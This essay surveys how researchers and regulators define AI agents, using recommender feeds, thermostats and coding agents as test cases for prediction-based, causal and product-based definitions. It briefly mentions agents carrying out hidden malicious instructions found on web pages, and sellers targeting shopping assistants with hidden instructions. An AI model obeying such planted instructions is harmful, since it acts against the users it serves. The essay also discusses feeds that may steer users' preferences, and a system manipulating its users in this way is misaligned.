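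*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this idea into a calculation. It begins with three of Dennett's cases. Newton's laws predict the whole path of a falling stone, while saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve of its path. A thermostat is borderline, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the target" are about equally simple descriptions. AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the program that proposes moves, only reacts to the board, but a mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

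In the calculation, an observer records a system's inputs and outputs and compares two sets of descriptions. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent description names a goal and derives the outputs that would best achieve it. Shorter descriptions start with more weight. In one idealised version the weight halves with every extra bit of length, so a description that is 10 bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Let D be the weighted average probability that the device descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and A the same average for the agent descriptions. If the observer starts with even odds, then

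P(agent) = A / (A + D)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Modelled as a device, the triangle reacts only to its last move and whatever is in front of it. Modelled as an agent, it heads for a balloon, with some mistakes. The table gives the negative natural logarithms of D and A, so lower numbers mean a better fit. Each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

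| Path of the triangle | Misfit as a device | Misfit as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon by a detour | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92% probability |

The straight path favoured the agent description over the device description by about 940 to 1. The detour took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the balloon was hard to reach, so a goal still explained the path better than reflexes did. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The misfit was 64.5 for the device description, compared with 30.3 for the agent description if agents may switch goals and 92.1 if they may not. The agent description therefore fitted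 better only if the observer assumed that agents can switch goals. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on such assumptions and call it a subjective probability.

By the same reasoning, a newest-first feed is a device, because "sort by date" predicts it exactly. A learned ranking model looks more like AlphaGo's policy network, because its mechanical description is very long, while "it shows whatever this user is most likely to engage with" is short. Freezing the model doesn't change this, because it still gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

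The case for calling the ranking model an agent is still weaker than it seems. To predict behavior from a goal, an observer has to know which actions would achieve it. In the grid this requires only a map, but in a feed it requires a model of how each user responds to each post, which could be as complicated as the ranking model itself. An engineer who can already see the predicted probabilities also has a very short mechanical description of the system, which multiplies them by the weights, adds the results and sorts the posts. For that engineer, the feed is about as borderline a case of agency as a thermostat. For a user who sees only the posts, describing the feed by its goal is probably more useful.

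### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. In their example, a mouse sees whether some cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal of getting cheese gives a move towards it a probability of 0.8. The score is the average log probability under that prediction minus the log probability under a coin toss:

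0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69. The maximum rises with the number of options. A thermostat that can only switch a heater on or off scores at most 0.69 per decision, but a feed that picks its top post from 1,000 candidates could score up to ln 1,000, or about 6.9. This measure can therefore put a feed well above a thermostat, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels barely separate the two.

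Researchers can also use the measure when they don't know the goal, by searching through a range of possible goals. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of somebody who suspects that a content recommender is trying to influence users' preferences but doesn't know how. However, the calculation requires running different policies in the system's environment, which an outsider who has only a log of what a feed showed can't do.

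A bigger weakness is that the score depends on which outcomes the observer measures. Any system that always gives the same output for the same input can get the maximum score when the outcomes measured are its own outputs. A feed would then count as perfectly goal-directed towards showing exactly the posts it shows, and so would any fixed list. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence for a goal that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a low score doesn't prove a system has no goal.

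Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse in a maze may want cheese, this particular piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its path to the cheese fits all three. In their view, measures of goal-directedness capture only how well a system fits the model somebody uses to describe it. Recommender feeds present the same difficulty. A post that raises clicks may also raise watch time and return visits, so a log of past rankings may not be enough to determine which of these the system is pursuing.

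Looking inside the system may not settle the question either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. But the networks were simple and linear, and the classifiers saw only raw weights, so the experiment is weak evidence that better tools would fail on large models.

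### Intervention: would the system adapt?

When two goals usually go together, an experiment can separate them and show which one the behaviour follows. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a definition of agency on experiments of this kind. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that customers reacted differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent in this sense, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

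They also use the rock example to object to Orseau and colleagues' method, which is based only on what a system actually does and so might count a lucky fit as a goal. They add that the method can't easily detect a goal when a system has very few possible behaviours. "Always go left" is already about as short as a description can be, so describing the system in terms of a goal can't make it shorter.

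Their main example is another mouse, which starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy. With probability p = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese either by arriving on the right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is there:

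P(cheese if it chooses right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Choosing left succeeds 30% of the time. If an experimenter changes q to 0.1, the two success rates swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should switch sides. Making the floor so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose has the same effect.

| | p | q | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left | Best choice |
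|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| Cheese usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Mouse usually slips | 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Both changes | 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |

A clockwork mouse that always turns right does as well as a real one in the first row, so those trials can't distinguish them, but the trials in the second and third rows can. The test is fair only if the mouse can discover the change. An experimenter who secretly changed only the last round would learn nothing, so Kenton and colleagues imagine repeated trials in which the mouse can learn from earlier rounds.

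Experiments like this can also identify the goal. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. An equivalent test for a feed would check whether it still responds to changes in users' opinions once those opinions no longer affect clicks.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the definition to derive a notion of "functional agency". One condition is that the system can represent how actions relate to outcomes. A ranking model arguably does this when it estimates how likely a user is to click on a post that the feed might show.

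### Thermostats, frozen policies and the processes that create them

Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat by itself fails the test. But if its designers had known about the alteration, they would probably have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.

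Kenton and colleagues apply the same distinction to reinforcement learning. Suppose a policy has learned to steer a simulated car towards a target. If somebody swaps left and right on the controls after the policy is frozen, it steers as before and drives away from the target. If the swap happens before training, training produces a policy that steers the other way. The training process adapts and so passes the test, while the frozen policy generally does not. They regard this as an insight about simple agents, which often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

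The prediction and causal tests disagree most clearly about a frozen AlphaGo network. For Orseau and colleagues it is a clear example of an agent, because assuming that it aims to win predicts its moves so well. Under the causal definition it is more like an elaborate thermostat. The prediction test is more useful for forecasting a system's next move in familiar conditions, and the causal test is more useful for working out what will happen once conditions change.

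The phrase "in general" allows exceptions. The language model in a coding agent may be frozen, but if a user tells it that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, it will probably stop using that command for copying. Kenton and colleagues point out that people pass the test easily because others can tell them about such changes in ordinary language, and the same seems true of the language model. A frozen ranking model can adapt much less. It responds to each user's recent history, but it cannot account for a more unusual change, such as a redesign of the app that makes people click on posts by accident.

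### The recommender example

Kenton and colleagues apply their method to a recommender that was meant to be safe. A feed may nudge users towards more extreme views because their clicks then become easier to predict. To prevent this, Tom Everitt and other researchers proposed in 2021 that the system choose content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than actual clicks. Changing the user's mind would not increase the predicted clicks, because the prediction would not depend on what the user came to think later.

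Whether this works depends on where the click model comes from. Engineers commonly build such a model from data on past users, who had reacted to earlier recommendations. If those users had reacted differently, the data would be different, the model would predict different clicks, and the system would choose different content. The policy therefore depends on how people change in response to what they see, even though the system never uses the current user's changed opinions. Kenton and colleagues note that Everitt's group probably meant the predictions to be derived in another way, but the original diagram of the system fits both readings.

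Suppose two groups of people at first click on 5% of angry posts and 6% of cooking posts. After weeks of seeing both, the first group has come to like angry posts more and clicks on 9% of them, while the second has tired of them and clicks on 3%. Both still click on 6% of cooking posts. A model trained on the first group's later clicks ranks angry posts first, and one trained on the second group's ranks cooking posts first. The groups differ only in how exposure changed them. Setting aside the effect of recent history, a ranker trained on the first group and then frozen would keep favouring angry posts if the company moved it to the second.

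Kenton and colleagues say that one can interpret such a recommender as influencing people in a goal-directed way, because it adapts to how its recommendations affect them. That seems too strong for some feeds. A shop that restocks whatever sold well last month will follow tastes that its own displays have changed, although nobody arranged the displays to change them. A myopic learner that is repeatedly retrained could likewise adapt to changes in users that its earlier versions caused, without favouring posts because they cause such changes. Systems that steer their users and systems that only follow them can both adapt in this way, so adaptation alone doesn't show which a system is doing. Experiments on preference shift address that question separately.

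The more secure conclusion is that the agent might be the ranking model together with its retraining loop, which can pass the causal test when the frozen ranker fails it. People may also adjust the weights, which gives a third candidate. The test can be applied to two changes in the world, one in which users start to respond differently to certain posts and one in which replies stop being of any value to the company.

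| What counts as the system | Adapts if users respond differently | Adapts if replies lose their value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen ranker | No, apart from changes in recent history | No |
| Ranker and automatic retraining | Yes | No |
| Ranker, retraining and the staff who set the weights | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, the feed would keep promoting posts that attract replies, because the reply weight stays the same. The loop pursues the weighted score, and only the staff adapt to the company's interests. This makes the claim that a feed has a goal of its own testable. A company could train copies of its system on simulated users who react in different ways and see which rankings change. Outsiders mostly can't run this test, because they control neither the log nor the training.

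In such a loop, the model only learns to predict responses and the sorting step only follows the predictions, so neither part seems to pursue engagement. Actor-critic systems in reinforcement learning have a similar structure. An "actor" chooses whatever a "critic" rates highest, and the critic learns only to predict the reward accurately. For a simple one-step version, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) proved in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that a coarser description, which treats the pair as a single agent maximising the reward, correctly represents the detailed description. By analogy, a predictor and a sorter could together pursue engagement even though neither does so alone, provided that the predictor keeps learning.

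### Does agency depend on the observer's frame?

All of these verdicts depend on what someone counts as part of the system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency in general depends on choices like this. They start from four common conditions for agency: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Each condition, they argue, requires a prior choice that is in some sense arbitrary.

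- Boundary: one can draw the line around a person holding a stick so that it includes the stick or leaves it out.
- Source of action: the answer in a causal model depends on which variables the modeller includes.
- Goal: a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C can be described as wanting 20°C, and a rock as wanting to roll downhill.
- Adaptation: a fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, which one observer may count as adapting and another as following an unchanging rule.

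Abel and colleagues support the second point by citing Kenton and colleagues, whose paper *Discovering Agents* contains an example of it. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are correct or not. If a model includes all three, the method labels the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the goal. If the model omits only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if it omits only the readings, the thermometer becomes the goal. Kenton and colleagues find each of these descriptions reasonable for its purpose.

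The causal test still has a definite answer once the system is specified. Experiments can determine, for example, whether "the ranking model without retraining" adapts. Similarly, a passenger walking towards the back of a moving train is going backwards relative to the train and forwards relative to the ground, so the direction is a matter of fact once the reference point is stated. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) also treats agency as relative to stated choices, such as what counts as outside the system and over what period, but denies that this is an arbitrary effect of the observer. It compares systems only under matching choices.

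The causal test also removes some of the freedom in assigning goals that Abel and colleagues describe. A rock would still roll downhill, and the broken thermostat would still output 20°C, even if doing so had quite different consequences, so the test doesn't count either outcome as a goal. Their point about adaptation is harder to answer. The coding agent that stops using a dangerous command has changed its policy if "policy" means its rule for the current task, but not if it means the fixed function that maps everything it has read to its next action. Anyone who applies the test to a frozen model that reads its own history has to choose between these definitions first.

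A more serious problem is that a wide enough boundary makes the test too easy to pass. If a thermostat and its designers are an agent, so are a hammer and its designers, who would have made a different hammer for different nails. The solution seems to be to ask which part adapts. Without the designers, nothing adapts, so the thermostat adds little to a group of people who were already agents. A feed with an automatic retraining loop, however, keeps adapting between human decisions. This difference doesn't depend on which frame one prefers.

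Jørgensen and colleagues give a more formal limit on what a change of frame can do. They concede that anything counts as an agent if it can be assigned a goal that every outcome satisfies equally, and they set these trivial agents aside. They then prove that grouping parts together can't produce a non-trivial agent if none of the parts responds to changes elsewhere, as long as the coarser description keeps all the distinctions among the group's inputs. By that result, combining a fixed-weight ranker with a sorting rule would not create a non-trivial agent.

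Treating a group as a single agent can lead to poor predictions. In one simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on pollution levels, and the researchers altered the citizens' preferences to test whether a model that treated each country as one agent could predict the outcome. Compared with a baseline that assumed no change, the model's error was 88.6% lower when countries followed the median voter, but 9.3% higher when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country.

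Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence altogether because it would make agency depend on perspective instead of being an objective feature of a system. They also distrust behaviour as evidence, because systems that behave alike can work very differently inside. They sort systems into three classes: those that only react, those that have a memory but process information by fixed rules, and those whose rules change as a result of their own activity. Only systems in the third class, which excludes ordinary thermostats, can be agents, though belonging to it does not guarantee agency.

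By this standard a frozen ranker seems to belong to the second class, because it combines a user's history with fixed parameters. With a retraining loop it seems to reach the third, because its own rankings shape the log that changes its parameters. The causal test gives nearly the same result, although Kagan and colleagues began with mechanisms instead of behaviour. But their result also depends on whether the retraining loop is part of the system, so they still have to choose a boundary. They acknowledge that boundaries are fuzzy when one information-processing system sits inside another.

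*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues that there is a regress here, because if an external agent is needed to mark a system off from its surroundings, something must also have marked off that agent. It instead looks for agency in systems that determine their own goals or norms. A feed whose staff choose the weights would fail that requirement, whether or not it is retrained. So would many systems that people now call agents, including a coding agent that only carries out a user's task. This concept of agency is therefore different from the one the causal test identifies, and much more demanding.

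Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that predictive or explanatory power could guide the choice. For feeds, the choice depends largely on the time span being studied. The ranker is effectively frozen when a regulator checks what a feed shows a new user this afternoon. But a researcher studying how a feed affects people over a year is dealing with many successive versions of the ranker, each trained on responses to earlier ones. If the researcher's boundary excludes retraining, it excludes the part of the system that adapts to those people.

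## The narrow view: agents plan and use tools for a user

Most definitions of AI agents that companies and regulators now use describe a language model that has access to software tools, receives a task from a user and works out the steps itself. None of the definitions they use involves a prediction score or an experiment. On this narrow view, the coding agent is an agent, but the thermostat, the robot vacuum, the image classifier and the feed recommender are not.

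### Workflows and agents

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for software developers by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, separates agents from workflows by what determines the next step. A workflow runs language models and tools through "predefined code paths", while in an agent the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

When a customer asks for a refund, a workflow might use a model to label the message as a refund request, fixed code to look up the order and a second model to draft a reply. In an agent, one model reads the message, checks the order history, finds that the shop charged the customer twice, issues the refund and updates the support ticket. A different message might lead it to take other steps in another order. Schluntz and Zhang describe such agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop. The model acts, reads the result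 and chooses its next action until the task is complete or the loop reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds. The agent may also pause for a person's judgement.

The line between workflows and agents is somewhat blurry. In one pattern that Anthropic lists as a workflow, a central model breaks a task into subtasks that nobody specified in advance and delegates them to other models. The central model directs much of the process, even if a programmer fixed the overall sequence of dividing, delegating and combining. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps.

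OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". A language model has to manage the steps, recognise when the task is finished and hand control back to the user if the model fails. It also needs tools for gathering information and taking action, and must choose among them as the task develops. The guide excludes simple chatbots, models that give a single response, and classifiers that label a text as positive or negative. It uses "workflow" for the sequence of steps an agent carries out, whereas Anthropic uses the word for systems that are not agents.

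Elsewhere, OpenAI has used two looser definitions that don't mention a language model. *Building agents* defines an agent as an AI system with instructions, guardrails and tools "to take action on the user's behalf". *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* defines it as a system that can "plan, decide, and act independently to achieve a goal" within limits that people set.

### Definitions from public bodies and researchers

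The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) describes AI agent systems as capable of "planning and taking autonomous actions that impact real-world systems or environments". They contain at least one generative AI model, which produces content such as text, and "scaffolding", the surrounding software that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". Organisations can deploy them with little or no human oversight, according to NIST's request for information about security (Federal Register, 2026). The trade publication MeriTalk reported that NIST wanted answers only about systems that can cause persistent changes outside themselves, which excludes ordinary chatbots.

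Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) instead describes common features: agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence "over multiple steps to achieve a user-defined goal". The guidance covers only agents built on generative models, though IMDA notes that other software agents follow fixed rules or use other neural networks.

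The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes AI agents from "agentic AI", though many people use the terms interchangeably. AI agents "perceive and act on their environment" with some independence, use tools when a goal requires it, and adjust to new inputs. "Agentic AI" generally refers to several coordinated agents that divide tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal supervision.

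Darous compared definitions from French and other European bodies for the CNIL, the French data protection authority, and concluded that language models are central to current usage, even where the definitions don't mention them. The Spanish data protection authority defines an agent as "an AI system that uses language models to achieve objectives". The European Commission's broader definition covers AI systems that process information from their environment and act on it. In Darous's view, the ability to change the state of other systems makes a system agentic, and access to information alone is not enough.

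The Australian government's *Background* page on agentic AI describes an agent that takes in inputs, keeps an internal state and pursues set goals by choosing actions, which it carries out through "APIs or other tools" (an API lets one program send requests to another). The page does not mention a language model.

The most exact criteria come from researchers who had to decide which products to include in a catalogue. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, required four properties:

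- Autonomy: the system can do most of a task alone, though it may need a person for critical decisions.
- Goal complexity: it accepts a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions and can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself.
- Environmental interaction: it has write access to a computer, so it can change things as well as read them, and it can choose its tools.
- Generality: it copes with vague instructions and adapts to new tasks.

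Products also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills, suitable for general tasks, and either widely searched for or made by a prominent developer. Staufer and colleagues selected 30 products from 95 candidates. They included Claude Code, which can do general work by writing code. They excluded GitHub Copilot because narrow coding tools were outside the catalogue's scope, although they still call coding-only systems agents.

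In the table below, "yes" means that the definition or its accompanying explanation treats the condition as part of being an agent.

| | Language model | Tools | Multi-step planning | Memory | Limited supervision | Acts for a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, practical guide | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Staufer and colleagues | No | Yes, with write access | Yes | No | Yes | No |
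| NIST | Yes, or another generative model | Yes | Yes | No | Possible | No |
| IMDA | Yes, for this guidance | Yes | Yes | Optional | To some degree | Yes |
| OECD, "AI agent" | No | As needed | No | No | To some degree | No |
| Spanish authority, in Darous | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Australia, *Background* | No | Yes | Optional | Yes, as internal state | No | No |

Tool use comes closest to being a requirement shared by all the definitions. Only the Australian definition firmly requires memory, which Bent included in the minimum for agency.

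Industry regulators have begun to use the category too. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy agentic AI products in financial services. A social media company that launched a payments agent would be part of that audience because of the agent, regardless of what kind of feed it ran.

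### The case for a narrow definition

Systems that meet these conditions can take many kinds of action, and nobody can list all the consequences in advance. IMDA uses the term "action-space" for the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow, and treats this separately from autonomy, the freedom to decide how to pursue a goal. An agent that uses a computer with a browser can do anything a person could do by clicking and typing.

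The variety of a system's possible actions matters, not their number. A feed that picks and orders 10 posts from 1,000 candidates can produce about 10³⁰ lists, but each is still a list of posts. A coding agent with access to a company's systems might delete a database, email a customer or spend money. Testers can evaluate a feed by measuring what it shows and how people respond, but with the coding agent they have to look for kinds of actions they may not have thought of.

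The two also need different safeguards. A company can let an agent read records but not change them, or require a person's approval before it makes a payment. These controls suit systems that take separate, identifiable actions, some of them irreversible, but nobody could approve every list a feed shows. Similarly, NIST treats agents separately because distinct risks arise when developers combine a model's outputs with the functions of other software. If a web page contains hidden malicious instructions, a chatbot might repeat them, but an agent might carry them out. Staufer and colleagues likewise note that chatbots often cause harm through people who act on their output, while agents can cause it directly, for example by hacking a website.

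A narrow definition is also easier to apply, because an evaluator can count tool calls and check whether a product has write access. Staufer and colleagues worked from product documentation, websites and demonstrations, whereas Kenton and colleagues' intervention test requires control over a system's training. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of 21 peer-reviewed articles, warns that a misleading definition could lead policymakers to the wrong approach. It excludes research on vehicles, drones and other physical devices on the grounds that governing them differs from governing software.

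### Why an ordinary feed falls outside

The six-step feed fails some of the conditions in the table and easily meets others.

- Language model: a feed may use one to work out what a post is about, but the model doesn't decide what the system does next. This is the weakest reason for excluding feeds, because replacing one kind of model with another need not change what users see.
- Tools: the feed's software queries databases and calls ranking models, but engineers have fixed which ones it calls and when. It can write to its own log and change what is on the screen, but cannot choose to send an email or buy something.
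- Multi-step planning: the feed has several steps, but they run in the same order on every visit. In Anthropic's terms it resembles a workflow. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by how much a model controls the flow of the program. Their lowest level is a model with no effect on that flow, and their highest is one that writes and runs new code. An ordinary ranker belongs at the lowest level. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning takes later rewards into account, but it still doesn't break a goal into subgoals or choose a procedure.
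- Memory: the feed passes, since it keeps each user's history.
- Limited supervision: it passes again, and more clearly than many products on the market, because no person reviews individual lists.
- Acting for a user: the user opens the app but assigns no task, and the company chooses the quantity that the system maximises.

The last condition, that an agent acts for a user, fits poorly with the debate about feeds. Critics worry about recommenders because a feed may serve the company at the user's expense. If an agent must act on the user's behalf, a feed that works against its users isn't an agent. "Acting for a user" is useful for describing a product, but it shouldn't settle whether a system has goals that conflict with anybody's interests.

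The broader official wordings don't clearly exclude feeds either. A feed processes information from its surroundings and influences them, as the Commission's wording requires. It also maintains an internal state and selects actions to achieve a defined goal, so it meets the Australian definition if its ranking software and databases count as "tools". Only the definitions that require a model to choose tools or plan its own steps clearly exclude feeds.

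### Does the definition follow the market?

One objection to the narrow view is that it describes whatever companies happen to be selling. Before generative models, "AI agent" also covered video game characters controlled by decision trees. According to Darous, searches for "AI agent" and "agentic AI" rose sharply from November 2024, and the terms now centre on generative models. NIST's examples of agents are current products that write code, manage email and calendars, and shop.

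The criteria have also changed. The 2024 edition of the AI Agent Index based its selection on Chan and colleagues' four characteristics, according to the index's *Further Details* page, but didn't name them as tests of tool use. A year later, its successor required three tool calls and write access. Companies don't always follow their own definitions. The first code example in OpenAI's practical guide is a "weather agent" whose only tool looks up the weather. Mitchell and colleagues found the word "agent" applied to systems ranging from those that give one response to one prompt to multi-step customer support. In *Building effective agents*, a blog post about Anthropic's guide, Willison complains that most people who use the term assume everyone else shares their definition.

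Defenders can reply that careful definitions restrain marketing. OpenAI doesn't call simple chatbots agents, and Anthropic uses the term "workflows" for some systems that its customers call agents. Guidance can also change with the technology. IMDA published its framework in January 2026 and revised it in May, adding controls and logging to its list of an agent's usual components.

This reply works for guidance that states its scope and that officials update often. It is less convincing for a statute, which may remain in force long after the products have changed. The language-model condition would probably age worst, because an agent built on another kind of model could have the same permissions and do the same damage. The Australian government and Staufer and colleagues both define agents without it.

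A fixed boundary also encourages companies to design around it. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven laws and policy frameworks, argues that their gaps can create safe harbours for the design decisions that determine whether an agentic system causes harm. A company might hard-code the order of a system's steps and call the system a workflow, even though one of the steps still deletes records. A threshold of three tool calls is reasonable for choosing products to catalogue, but it would make a poor legal exemption because a single call can delete a database.

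### Few kinds of action, very large reach

A feed takes only one kind of action, but it can affect a large part of the population on the same day. Suppose 100 million people each open a feed ten times a day, and one list in a million seriously harms the person who sees it. The feed then causes 1,000 serious harms a day. These numbers are invented, but they show why the variety of a system's actions is a poor measure of its total effect. A feed's errors can also have a common cause, since one badly chosen weight changes the ranking for everybody.

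The narrow definitions leave out how many people a system affects. IMDA's two concepts cover what an agent can do and how freely it can do it. Staufer and colleagues do consider impact, but only for systems that already meet their conditions for agency, so they would exclude a feed even if it had a billion users. The OECD comes closer when it suggests that future typologies could sort systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact.

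Supporters of the narrow view can reasonably answer that a category for agents doesn't have to contain every dangerous system. The Digital Services Act regulates recommenders without calling them agents, and a safeguard such as approval before payment wouldn't make feeds safer. Including recommenders in the category would make its rules vaguer.

Leaving recommender feeds out of the definition does no harm if a regulator uses "agent" to decide which systems need permission controls. But the omission matters if a government or a research funder uses the term to decide which AI systems deserve attention at all, because the definition doesn't show that systems outside it are safer.

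### Recommenders built from agents

Some recommenders may soon meet the narrow conditions. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo (2026), in *The Future is Agentic*, start from the ordinary case, in which a system takes a user's history and a set of candidates, scores them once and returns a ranked list. An agentic recommender instead goes through a cycle of observing, planning, acting and checking its results. They divide the possible functions into three layers:

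- The recommendation layer finds candidates, ranks them and assembles the set that the user sees.
- The interaction layer handles conversation. It asks about preferences, clarifies requests and explains suggestions.
- The orchestration layer chooses tools, coordinates agents, manages memory and verifies results.

The main example is a parent planning a Mickey Mouse birthday party. The system asks about colours and diets, and the parent says the food must be gluten-free. It then calls separate agents to search for cakes, decorations and party favours, while another checks that the items match and meet the restrictions. When the parent asks for a larger cake and some balloons, the system revises the collection while keeping it on theme and gluten-free.

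Such a system counts as an agent under the narrow view because it has an orchestration layer. An ordinary feed has only the recommendation layer, and replacing its ranker with a language model that sorts the list in a single step would not make it an agent. Adding conversation without tools or planning would give it the abilities of a chatbot.

| | Ordinary feed | Language model that ranks once | Party planner |
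|---|---|---|---|
| Language model directs the process | No | No | Yes |
| Chooses tools | No | No | Yes |
| Multi-step planning | No | No | Yes |
| Memory | Yes | Only the history it receives | Yes |
| Limited supervision | Yes | Yes | Yes, between the user's replies |
| Acts for a user | Doubtful | Doubtful | Partly |

The final "partly" reflects who runs the planner. The parent supplies the goal, but a shop could build the system and add the shop's own ranking objectives. The planner also only proposes items, so unless it can place an order or change some other outside system, it seems to fail Staufer and colleagues' write-access condition and to fall outside NIST's request about persistent changes. Adding a "buy" tool could remove that doubt without changing how the planner recommends items.

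Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo say their framework centres on language models but isn't limited to them, so an older ranker, a rule-based controller or even a human reviewer could act as one of the agents. They also warn that adding a language model or more modules doesn't in itself improve a system. In a pilot experiment on Amazon shopping data, they compared how well a single model call and several multi-agent designs predicted a user's next item. On representative samples, the single call was Pareto-efficient, meaning no alternative did better in one respect without doing worse in another. Splitting up the task or combining several rankings helped mainly for users with very varied histories. Companies with stable, high-volume ranking tasks therefore have a reason to keep ordinary feeds.

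### Recommenders whose audience is an agent

An agent can also be on the receiving end. Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, considers personal assistants that run on the user's side and shop across several platforms. An ordinary recommender's task has roughly this form:

(user, time, past interactions, candidates) → ranked list

When an assistant makes the request, Sun adds an explicit goal:

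(user or assistant, time, goal, past interactions, candidates that fit the goal) → ranked list

A user might ask an assistant to find a laptop under 1.2 kg with at least 16 hours of battery life. The assistant can check whether each suggestion meets these requirements and compare offers from competing shops. It meets all the usual conditions of the narrow view, including acting for a user. The recommender that answers its request may still be a ranker that scores items once, and supplying results to an agent doesn't make it an agent. But its ranking can now lead to a purchase without any person looking at the list.

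*Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how much of a choice people can hand over depends on whether they can state their preferences in advance, whether a machine can check the outcome, and how much is at stake. Reordering printer paper is easy to delegate. Choosing what to watch is harder, even though little is at stake, because people often discover what they want only by looking and no program can verify that they enjoyed it. Sun reaches the same conclusion about content feeds, because an assistant can't be entertained or informed on someone's behalf.

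Both papers therefore predict that feeds will go on serving people, though assistants may filter them first. Abdollahpouri and colleagues give the example of a morning briefing on AI policy that an agent assembles for a person to read. With such filtering, engagement would be a weaker sign of interest, because a click might come from an assistant checking a page its user never sees. Adverts that depend on attracting a person's attention would also lose value, and sellers might instead target assistants with misleading product data or hidden instructions.

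Sun describes three parties with different objectives. The person wants a suitable laptop but can only partly explain what that means. The assistant optimises for a written approximation of those wishes, and the platform tries to increase sales and revenue. Under the narrow view, only the assistant is an AI agent, although the platform's recommender also chooses items to meet an objective the company set.

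## The view that the agent is the company, not the software

Some writers argue that a recommender would not be an agent even if it planned, used tools and learned from its users. One argument is that agency requires something no optimiser has, such as reasons or norms of its own. Another is that the agent behind a feed is the company, which chooses the objective, sets the weights and keeps the profits.

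### Acting for a reason

*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) points out that philosophers mostly reserve "agent" for systems that things can be "up to". An electric door interacts with its surroundings, but how it does so isn't up to the door. It is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, though not whether it sheds hair. By this standard AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is not an agent, because people decided what it would predict and how it would learn to do so.

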